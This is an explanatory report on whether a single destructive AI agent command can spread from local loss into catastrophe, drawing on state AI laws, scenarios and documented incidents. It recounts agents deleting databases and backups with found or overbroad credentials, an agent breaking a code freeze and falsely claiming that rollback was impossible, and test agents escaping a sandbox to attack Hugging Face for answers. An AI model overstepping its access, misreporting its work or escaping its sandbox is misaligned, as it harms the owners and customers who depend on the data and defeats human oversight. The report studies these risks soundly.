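# Whether one destructive action by an AI agent can grow from local damage into catastrophe

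## The objection that damage stays local

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Companies use agents to write and repair code, manage databases and run the rented computers that their services depend on. Agents have deleted databases, drives and code repositories with single commands, and so far the damage has usually been limited to one organisation. This record supports an objection to the idea that such a mistake could grow into a catastrophe. The objection is that a bad command harms whoever gave the agent its access, and that the systems everyone needs are better protected. The opposing view is that some commands affect systems that spread the damage to others.

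### What a tool call can reach

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a database connection. The model writes out an action, and a surrounding program executes it and returns the result. The model then writes the next action. Each of these actions is a tool call. It may be a shell command (an instruction to a computer's operating system), a database statement or a request to a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers and storage).

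How much a call can affect depends on the program's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens it presents to prove that it may do something. The receiving system checks whether the credentials permit the action, not whether the action is wise, so it will normally carry out a valid delete statement whether a person, a scheduled script or an AI agent sent it. Errors by people and ordinary automation are therefore good evidence of what one command can do, but much poorer evidence of how often an agent would issue such a command.

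Suppose an online shop asks an agent to empty the test copy of its order database. The agent sends the database server one statement that removes every table. If the agent's credential opens only the test copy, the shop loses practice data. If somebody reused the live database's credential and the agent's settings point there, the same statement erases the customers' orders. If the credential also covers the backups, the shop may lose what it needs to restore those orders, as happened to PocketOS, the company in the next section. The agent's judgement is the same in all three cases, but the amount of damage depends on what the credential lets it reach.

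A call is destructive when it deletes, overwrites, disables or corrupts something of value, so deleting temporary files does not count. Disabling a server is often the mildest of these harms, because someone can switch it back on. Corruption can be the worst, because wrong values may go unnoticed until the backups contain them too.

Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one action can damage, directly or through other systems. An agent's credentials limit the direct damage, but not the damage that follows when other systems lose something they rely on. Most of the disagreement below is about the size of that indirect damage.

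### Levels of harm

Local loss is harm limited to one organisation and the people who deal with it directly. It can still be ruinous, since a firm that loses its only customer records may close.

The next level up comes from recent American state laws on AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of such a model will "materially contribute to" either of two outcomes: "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or else "more than one billion dollars" of "damage to, or loss of, property arising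 from a single incident". Size alone is not enough. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving "expert-level assistance" towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
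- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rewritten bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), sets the threshold at "more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars in damage" and lists the same three kinds of conduct in almost the same words. Illinois followed with a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

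On a plain reading, an accidental outage falls outside both California's law and New York's, however much it costs. Neither law mentions outages, so an outage counts only if it involves one of the three kinds of conduct. Suppose an agent with a valid credential misunderstands its task and deletes a configuration on which hospitals and banks depend, at a cost of three billion dollars. The agent has not helped anyone build a weapon. Neither statute defines "cyberattack", but the word ordinarily means a hostile act, and this was a mistake made with valid access. The listed crimes do not fit either, because theft and extortion involve taking something, and the list omits criminal damage to property, the offence that most resembles a destructive call. Nor has the agent evaded anyone's control if it used a permission that its user gave it.

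That answer is less certain if the agent worked around a restriction or kept going after being told to stop. An incident in July 2026 comes much closer to evasion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena still doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report the incident. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception of the developer in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

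One of the harm-based kinds is loss of control of a frontier model that causes any death or bodily injury, a far lower threshold than fifty casualties. An outage that hurt a single hospital patient could qualify, but only if the agent's mistake amounted to a loss of control, which neither statute defines.

The first version of New York's act would have come closer to covering accidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least a billion dollars in damages. Outside the weapons cases, it covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime of "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a person did it. A command that a human operator would have been reckless to send might have met that test if the penal law contained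 a matching offence, but the rewrite dropped this wording.

Both current laws count damage to tangible and intangible property toward the billion-dollar threshold but exclude falls in the value of shares. Deleted data fits "loss of property" fairly well. A week of cancelled flights or idle staff fits it badly, though such losses make up much of the cost of a large outage. In the cases that follow, this report therefore uses the legal threshold for catastrophe only as a measure of size, meaning roughly a billion dollars of damage or dozens of deaths from one incident, regardless of the conduct that caused it.

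*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages, according to a review by Baum (2009). That is about 200,000 times the legal threshold in deaths and 10,000 times in damages. A command could far exceed the legal threshold and still fall far short of a global catastrophe, so proof that one had crossed the legal threshold would be only weak evidence that one could cause a global catastrophe.

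Some errors fall between local loss and the legal threshold because they reach many organisations but do little harm to each. They matter here because they show that damage can spread beyond the organisation where it began, even when the total stays small.

### The five premises

Put at full strength, the objection goes like this.

1. **A call acts only on what its credentials reach.** An agent without a key to a power station's controls cannot shut the station down, however poor its judgement. The limit is mechanical and does not depend on the model behaving well. It does depend on the receiving system enforcing it, and the Hugging Face break-in shows capable agents getting past such a barrier through a software flaw. That was a deliberate search for a way through, though, and a long way from an ordinary mistaken deletion.

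2. **What the credentials reach is usually one organisation's property.** Companies issue keys to their own systems. If a bakery chain's agent wipes the bakery chain's records, its customers can buy bread elsewhere and its suppliers still have their own accounts.

3. **The loss can mostly be undone or absorbed.** Firms keep backups, code repositories keep earlier versions, and some services hold deleted material for a while before erasing it. What nobody can restore, a firm can often rebuild by hand, charge to insurance or write off. The premise is weakest where the same credential opens both the original and the copy.

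4. **Systems whose loss would be catastrophic have redundancy and checks, so no single command is enough.** Redundancy means spare equipment that takes over when the main equipment fails. Checks include a second person's approval and interlocks, which refuse dangerous instructions. Even writers who worry about AI accidents grant part of this. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, point to the long history of reliability engineering, which keeps nuclear facilities and chemical plants safe through sensor failures and natural disasters.

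5. **An agent that judges consequences badly will show it in small failures before anyone gives it such access.** Agents begin with modest jobs. If one tends to delete first and look afterwards, somebody loses a folder or a database, word gets round, and the people who run a power grid keep their keys to themselves. On this view the incidents so far are the warning system doing its work.

For most agents, limited access and the ability to recover are enough to keep damage local. Redundancy and early warning matter only for the few agents connected to systems on which a great many people depend. For those agents, the objection holds if early warning exposes a badly behaved one before anyone gives it access, or if redundancy lets the system withstand its commands.

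However, both safeguards depend on people knowing which systems are dangerous. Operators of nuclear plants know this about their systems, but the maintainer of a small piece of software used in thousands of other products may not, and may give an agent access to it as casually as the bakery chain does. In that case the agent's credentials are valid, the software belongs to one organisation, and no one has thought to require a second approval.

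The premise about early warning also requires that the fault show up in small tasks and that people notice it and act on it. The fault may not show up if it appears only under conditions that small tasks never produce. The premise also concerns agents that habitually judge badly, so it is less reassuring about an agent with a good record that makes one rare mistake. "How likely an AI agent is to issue a command that spreads" covers that case.

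### Three routes to wider damage

People who reject this objection can accept that credentials confine the first effect of a call. They argue that harm can then spread through critical infrastructure, shared dependencies, and automated systems that amplify an error. Arnold and Toner set out the reasoning behind much of this argument in 2021, before agents built on language models existed. They wrote about machine learning in general, and their scenarios are fictional, though they modelled most of them on real incidents.

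**Critical infrastructure** means power grids, hospitals, air traffic networks and other systems that a whole region needs to function. A command that touches only one utility's property can still leave millions of people without electricity. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, software directs a utility's power plants for profit during a heat wave, but its designers didn't account for wear on the equipment. The software's rapid commands push the turbines past their physical limits. Dozens of turbines fail in the fifth week, and the grid becomes unstable and blacks out.

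This kind of damage can cascade, with one failure causing others, each of which can cause more. Arnold and Toner write of "ripple effects" in systems whose parts depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. Some cascades die out after a step or two and others grow, depending on how many further failures each failure causes on average (discussed in "What decides whether damage spreads"). The scenario also weakens the premise about recovery, because a backup can restore a database but not a broken turbine.

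**Shared dependencies** are software or services that many organisations rely on. They make possible fan-out, in which one action reaches many systems at once because they all take the same update, record or service. In another of the invented cases, a maker of driverless taxis adds a feature that brakes when the vehicle's camera detects a face near the windshield. It works when engineers test it by stepping in front of moving cars. The company sends the update to its entire fleet while buses in several cities are carrying posters of a singer's face. The taxis brake hard beside the buses, causing thousands of collisions.

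Arnold and Toner count "systems with many instances" among the conditions that make severe accidents more likely, and they compare the problem to Microsoft Windows, which hackers attack because so many people use it. They are thinking of a flaw in one AI model that runs in many places. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary file that an agent uploads or alters, if enough machines accept it automatically. Redundancy is limited for the same reason. A spare machine protects against the failure of the original only if the two can fail separately, and a spare that installs the same bad update fails along with the original.

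The last way damage can spread is through **automated systems that amplify an error** before people can correct it. In a third scenario, an engineer at a grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of electricity into a public feed. Someone corrects the mistake within seconds, but a utility's software has already shut down several large plants in response, and the region loses power. The software worked as designed, yet it turned a person's small, easily reversed error into a blackout.

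Automation can also do harm more slowly, by repeating an error until someone stops it. Arnold and Toner imagine a program that distributes New York City's ambulances among hospitals and, on New Year's Day, begins sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens. Each wrong instruction does limited damage, but patients die because the instructions continue until morning. Dispatchers see the odd pattern but don't intervene, because the program's strange decisions have always turned out to be right.

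The dispatchers' behaviour bears on the premise that small failures serve as early warnings and make people cautious. Arnold and Toner expect long stretches of success to make people careless, because users come to trust a system that seems reliable and stop watching it. They add that testing a sample of a system's decisions can show acceptable behaviour on average and still give no confidence about extreme cases, and that competition pushes companies and governments to deploy systems before they are ready. Whether caution or carelessness is stronger probably depends on the setting. A spectacular deletion that is well known in the industry may well make firms more careful about handing out credentials, but they may relax again after a year without trouble.

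Invented scenarios can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how often such a chain occurs or whether real grids and hospitals have safeguards that the scenarios omit. The actual AI accidents that Arnold and Toner list are crashes of self-driving cars, arrests based on false facial recognition matches, and a hospital algorithm biased against Black patients. Those harms came from many separate decisions, rather than from one command that spread. The deadliest real example in the brief, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, killed hundreds of people and involved no machine learning.

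More recent evidence mainly weakens the premise about credentials, that an agent can touch only what its owner meant it to touch. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should apply SB 53, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. This evidence does not show how far damage would spread once an agent gains such access, which depends on the systems it reaches.

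## A database and its backups deleted in one call

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that stored the database. The premise about recovery looked weakest here, because one credential gave access to both the database and its backups.

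### From a test system to the live data

Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the service where developers test changes before customers see them.

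The agent ran into a credential mismatch there and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token it could use to send the request and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with the volume's ID. Railway's system accepted the token and erased the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and, according to Crane, the backups.

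When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. It also quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked for them. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any mistake, so the agent's account is weak evidence of why it acted. The instructions are better evidence because they were in place and did not prevent the call.

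Nobody approved the deletion, but the token permitted it. Crane complains that every Railway token can do everything and that nothing on the screen warned of this. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have helped much. The workspace and project limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token for the live project alone could apparently still have deleted this volume.

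The damage then reached PocketOS's customers. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked all later reservations and accounts, and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but still in the payment system, which went on billing them.

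Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and the writing of the post. By then the rental companies were working again from the old backup, with large gaps, and Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

### What PocketOS lost for good

On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer had all its data back. Computing says the recovery took two days. Early reports had wrongly described the loss as permanent. Among them was Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), which said PocketOS had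 lost the months of data since its last usable backup.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the recovered data came from the provider's own backups. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab adds that the customer's ordinary backups had only looked unavailable in the dashboard, a side effect of how the old deletion request worked. So apparently no data was permanently lost, but the rental companies lost a Saturday's business, and they and PocketOS lost the hours they spent on reconstruction.

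Another Railway customer had made almost the same mistake eleven days earlier and got a very different answer. In a support request titled *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) explained that two volumes were in conflict and that the attempt to fix this had deleted the wrong one, again through volumeDelete. The post mentions no AI agent, so this was probably a person's error. The customer asked for any backup from Railway's infrastructure, but an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

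That reply is hard to reconcile with disaster backups for every customer. Perhaps no usable copy of that volume existed, or perhaps Railway helped later through another channel. Crane may also have got a better result because the complaint was public and reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If so, a copy that only the provider can reach is less dependable than Crane's case suggests, because someone at the provider has to decide to look for it.

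### Delayed deletion

Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented most of this. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, the system scheduled the deletion and gave the customer 48 hours to cancel it. According to an earlier description by Abdelwahab, the software marks the volume for deletion at a later time and emails the owner a restoration link. Deletion requests sent directly by other software skipped the delay, and the agent had sent its request this way.

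After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer. The new delay was working by August, when a customer who had deleted some unused volumes complained that they were still there. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon later acknowledged that the deletions had worked, but the volumes stayed on the list during the waiting period and the customer had kept repeating the command. An agent that checked the same list could also conclude that the deletions had failed and look for another way to delete the volumes, and the data would be protected only if that method had the delay too.

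It also depends on somebody noticing the deletion within two days, which is easy when a live service stops but much less certain for an archive that people open once a year. The delay covers only the deletion of whole volumes, so it doesn't protect against a valid database statement that empties the tables inside one.

### Replit and DataTalks.Club

Two earlier deletions ended in much the same way. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted the application's live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote in a post, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (reproduced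 in LatestLY, 2025).

The false report was itself dangerous because an owner who believed it might have given up or overwritten the remaining data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode that lets the agent plan without changing live code.

A person played a larger part in the second case. DataTalks.Club runs free online courses. On February 26, 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources in bulk. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its destroy command removes everything on that list.

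In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes changing laptops and leaving the state file, Terraform's list of what it manages, on the old one. Without that list, Terraform started building a second copy of everything. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched the old file. The agent unpacked that file into the working folder, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform instead of the duplicates. The agent then proposed terraform destroy as a simpler way to finish cleaning up. Grigorev thought this logical and let the command run.

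The command removed the database, the network around it and the servers. Amazon's database service deleted the automated snapshots along with the database, and these were the nightly copies Grigorev was counting on. The platform held two and a half years of student work, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev upgraded to a more expensive support plan, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that did not appear in the customer console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev writes that without it, the records of older courses would have been lost permanently.

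Claude Code had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the new site's setup separate from the old one, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month. Following that advice would probably have prevented the loss, so the agent's poor judgement is only part of the explanation. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev mainly blames a process that let the agent reach the live system at all. Grigorev considers blocking particular commands a weaker defence, because a capable agent can write a small program that has the same effect as a blocked command.

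### The same mistake with newer models

Anthropic's later models have made similar mistakes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database of a developer's personal website on July 28, 2026. It used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. One Prisma command uses a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties at the start of every run. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

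Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports that the site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Backups restored only part of this, and the developer had to rebuild other parts from whatever had survived elsewhere. Prisma's newest version doesn't use the shadow database. But Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, admits that no tool can stop an agent that has the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

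In August, a developer named Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of a deletion safeguard. Guillemot had asked for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the script would recognise the home directory as dangerous to delete, and it did. But the agent had used the same variable name for the check and for the clean-up that followed, so the clean-up deleted the home directory. Guillemot had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from code repositories, session logs and other sources. A similar story from September, in which Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online, as TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*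 notes.

These cases show that newer models can still do this, though not how often they do.

### What would have happened without the last copy

Kaya and colleagues see a pattern in the three main cases, in which instructions did not stop the agent but a layer it could not reach saved the data. The pattern is clearest for DataTalks.Club, where even the owner could not see the surviving copy, and it also fits PocketOS. It is less certain for Replit, where the agent was wrong about the rollback but may never have tried to remove the saved versions.

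These cases support the premise that organisations can mostly undo or absorb a loss, but recovery depended largely on arrangements that providers had made for their own reasons. Crane and Grigorev had counted on backups that were deleted along with the data, and each recovered from a copy he had not planned on. Lemkin's data was also recoverable, although the agent had just told him that no copy existed.

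The premise about credentials holds literally, since the PocketOS token gave no access outside PocketOS's account, but that is little reassurance if the owner does not know what the token can access. The next premise, that credentials usually reach one organisation's property, also holds. However, PocketOS was a small shared dependency, so the deletion affected many other businesses and their customers at the rental counter. The incident did not test the premise about redundancy, because none of the systems was important enough.

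The evidence on whether early warnings lead to fixes is mixed. Replit and Railway both fixed the weakness within days of a widely publicized failure. But Railway's staff had described the same weakness to a customer eleven days before the agent found it, and changed nothing until the second case drew public attention. The publicity around Replit in 2025 also didn't stop PocketOS from leaving a powerful token in a file that an agent could read.

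There is some reason to think an agent might have deleted the last copy too if it had been within reach. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ordinary database tasks that contained hidden hazards. In 215 of the 392 trials that ended in permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup of the orders table, which the researchers had stored beside the original. Some of these deletions followed instructions, because one task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. The researchers had also planted an administrator's credential in a table. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, found it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, much as the agent at PocketOS used the token it found. Larger models may behave differently.

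PocketOS would have lost three months of bookings, as the early reports described, except for what Crane could reconstruct, and some rental companies might have left or sued. DataTalks.Club would have lost its older courses. A Swedish television production had a similar loss in October 2026, when the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge* was lost and the backup system failed. The producers had to cut the season again from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor".

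If no copy of the data had survived, each of these losses would have been more severe, because the owner could not have recovered the data, but not many more people would have been affected. The number of people who suffer while data is unavailable depends on who was relying on it, and in these cases that was one firm, its customers and sometimes their customers.

The copy that saved PocketOS was one of Railway's own disaster backups, which only a Railway credential could delete. Such a credential would presumably also give access to other customers' backups, so a mistake made with it could destroy the last copies of many companies' data at once. People, automation and agents do work with that level of access, including Amazon's own agent, Kiro, discussed in "Errors inside a cloud provider's control systems".

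## How much an agent's mistake usually destroys

The losses at PocketOS and the other companies in the last section became known because they made good stories, so they are a poor guide to the usual loss. Three studies from 2026 give a better idea. One is an experiment with databases, and the other two examine hundreds of user-reported incidents.

### Losses in a controlled experiment

Kaya and colleagues asked whether the damage from an agent's mistake depends on the model, the restrictions on the agent's account, or the database engine (the software that stores the data and carries out statements on it). They registered their hypotheses and the rules for judging them before the main run.

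In the first of the experiment's two layers, which involved no AI, scripts applied 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or overwriting every row, to four database engines that keep data in tables. After each mistake, the researchers tried to recover the data with whatever the engine offered. Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to PostgreSQL destroyed protected records for good, as did 18 of 21 on MySQL and MariaDB and 15 of 17 on SQLite. None did when the researchers had first set up the minimum backup that each vendor documents. But they had made that backup just before the mistake, and nobody had added data since, so the result confirms that the vendors' instructions work but doesn't show how much a busy company would recover. On SQLite, where the backup is a plain copy of the file, a restore would lose anything recorded since the copy. The backups for the other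 three engines include a log of later changes, which the owner can replay up to the moment of the mistake.

The second layer tested live agents on nine engines in 9,468 trials. Each agent worked for an invented shop with a live database and a test copy. The tasks sounded routine but contained a hazard. In one, the disk was nearly full and the agent had to free space at once. In another, a customer-support note told any automated assistant to delete all cancelled orders. Every fiftieth record was protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent destroyed or altered a protected record without good reason and the engine's own undo could not restore it.

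The table gives the share of trials that ended this way, out of about 432 per engine and setting. "Original records" leaves out trials in which the agent lost only a backup copy of the orders table.

| Engine | Any permanent loss, default account | Original records, default account | Any permanent loss, restricted account | Original records, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
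| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | about 6% | no user accounts | no user accounts |

The agents were not more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected records in 62 of the 432 trials with the default account. But Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, and the researchers recovered everything from the snapshots. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, so somebody has to notice the deletion within that time to recover it. The researchers added tests of both kinds of recovery after seeing their first results, and ran them within seconds of the deletion.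 MySQL data may be easier to recover in practice than in these trials, because the set-up had cleared the change log that a real server could use to rebuild its data.

The choice of model affected permanent loss about as much as the choice of engine. With default accounts, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. In more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the agents destroyed only the backup copy. They permanently lost original records in 177 trials, or a little under 5%.

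The restricted accounts followed the principle of least privilege, granting only the permissions a job needs. Most could not drop or empty a whole table, but they could still change and delete rows. The restrictions helped a lot on Valkey, where nearly all the losses of original records came from commands that wipe a whole database. On PostgreSQL they mainly protected the backup copy, and the loss of original records stayed at 4.9%. When PostgreSQL blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table to free space, the agent deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 trials. The same happened in 8 of 36 trials on MySQL.

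The models' lack of skill did not limit the damage either. With default accounts, they completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, yet they permanently lost protected records in 17% of hazardous tasks on Kafka and 19% on Valkey. Wiping a database takes only a short command and no knowledge of what it contains.

The researchers put a hazard into most of the tasks, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. The models were also small enough to run on one laptop, and the strongest commercial models might do better. "How likely an AI agent is to issue a command that spreads" covers how often current models attempt destructive actions. The main limitation for the question of spread is that each trial used one database on one server with nothing depending on it, so the experiment could only measure damage inside the database.

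### Losses that users reported

Damage could have spread in any of the cases reported by real users, but nobody controlled the conditions or chose which cases became public. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They analyzed harm in 207 of the reports, of which 158 were incidents with confirmed damage and 49 were demonstrations of an attack.

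Agents overwrote files in 44% of these cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached outside the project, meaning the folder in which the agent was working. This is little evidence of spread, because the harm fell on system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%), usually on the same person's computer. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which is what that character stands for in a shell command.

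In a later case, the damage also spread outside the folder the agent was working in. The developer whose 48,218 files Claude Code deleted in September had told it to work only on copies. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. The clean-up followed them to the live files. It also destroyed the stored contents of the version history, which a developer would normally use to recover the files.

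Among the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, 40% were unrecoverable (the user lost all the affected data in 23% and part of it in 17%). Another 31% were easy to reverse, for example by restoring an earlier version from the project's history, and 29% took substantial work to reverse. Some of the unrecoverable cases are leaks of information such as passwords, which can't be taken back once an attacker has them.

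These figures only narrowly support the premise that losses can mostly be undone. The support is stronger if the premise also covers losses that people can absorb, since losing a week of unsaved code is permanent but not a disaster. Late discovery makes recovery harder. Most users noticed the damage at once, but 10% found out later and 8% never did. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had happened.

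Better tools could make more mistakes recoverable. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tests with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked at a wider range of harm. They started from 16,586 entries in the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools, where users report faults. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as genuine safety failures. None depended on a malicious user. An incident could count under several headings:

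- system degradation, meaning that something stopped working or worked worse, in 411 incidents (75.1%);
- data loss in 170 (31.1%);
- a security breach in 101 (18.5%);
- financial loss in 48 (8.8%).

The reviewers rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical, the top two grades of a five-point scale. But their examples of a critical failure are the deletion of about 3,000 lines of working code and a wasted $2,400. In the second case, an agent set up an enterprise-grade cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed only when the bill arrived six months later. The legal threshold for catastrophe is more than 400,000 times $2,400. The scale was made for software projects, and its worst grade includes losses that any larger company would hardly notice, so "60% high or critical" describes the harm to a project.

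### Whether any recorded case spread

Neither of these studies classifies incidents by how many organisations they affected, so their totals can't show how widely the damage usually spreads. The accidents they describe in detail each harmed one developer or team. Two broader collections include some cases in which the harm spread further.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and checked them against the most detailed source they could open. They kept 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. In 72 of these, the agent did real damage outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases. Financial losses could be large, as in a mistaken wallet transfer of $441,000, though that is less than 0.05% of the legal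 threshold.

Their collection includes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where agents in OpenAI's tests reached another organisation without a human attacker directing them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had opened, and 700 joined the attack, which moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. This is clear evidence that harm from agents can cross from one organisation to another, but much weaker evidence about a single mistaken command, because the agents had to break into each new system themselves. The same is true of the OpenAI agent that accessed Australian government health portals, which the government began investigating in September. No shared update or service spread an error between systems in either case.

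*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events up to September 2026. In 92 of them the system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those harmed somebody. Two records elsewhere in the registry come closer to fan-out. In one, somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. The other was a research demonstration with more than 30,000 downloads, in which people acted on a model's output and some companies adopted the result in their code. The section "A package uploaded to a public software registry" discusses that route.

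PocketOS is also a modest example, because the deletion harmed its customers. But in none of the cases that these works describe individually did shared software spread an agent's accidental destructive call to many unrelated organisations. How reassuring this is depends on how good the reports are and how rare an event they could be expected to include.

### Who reports and what stays out of sight

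Most of this evidence comes from software developers who complain in public. Issue trackers supplied 205 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports and all 547 incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290, which may reflect its popularity and busy tracker more than its safety. The collections also overlap, and several include the Replit deletion, so adding them together would count some incidents twice.

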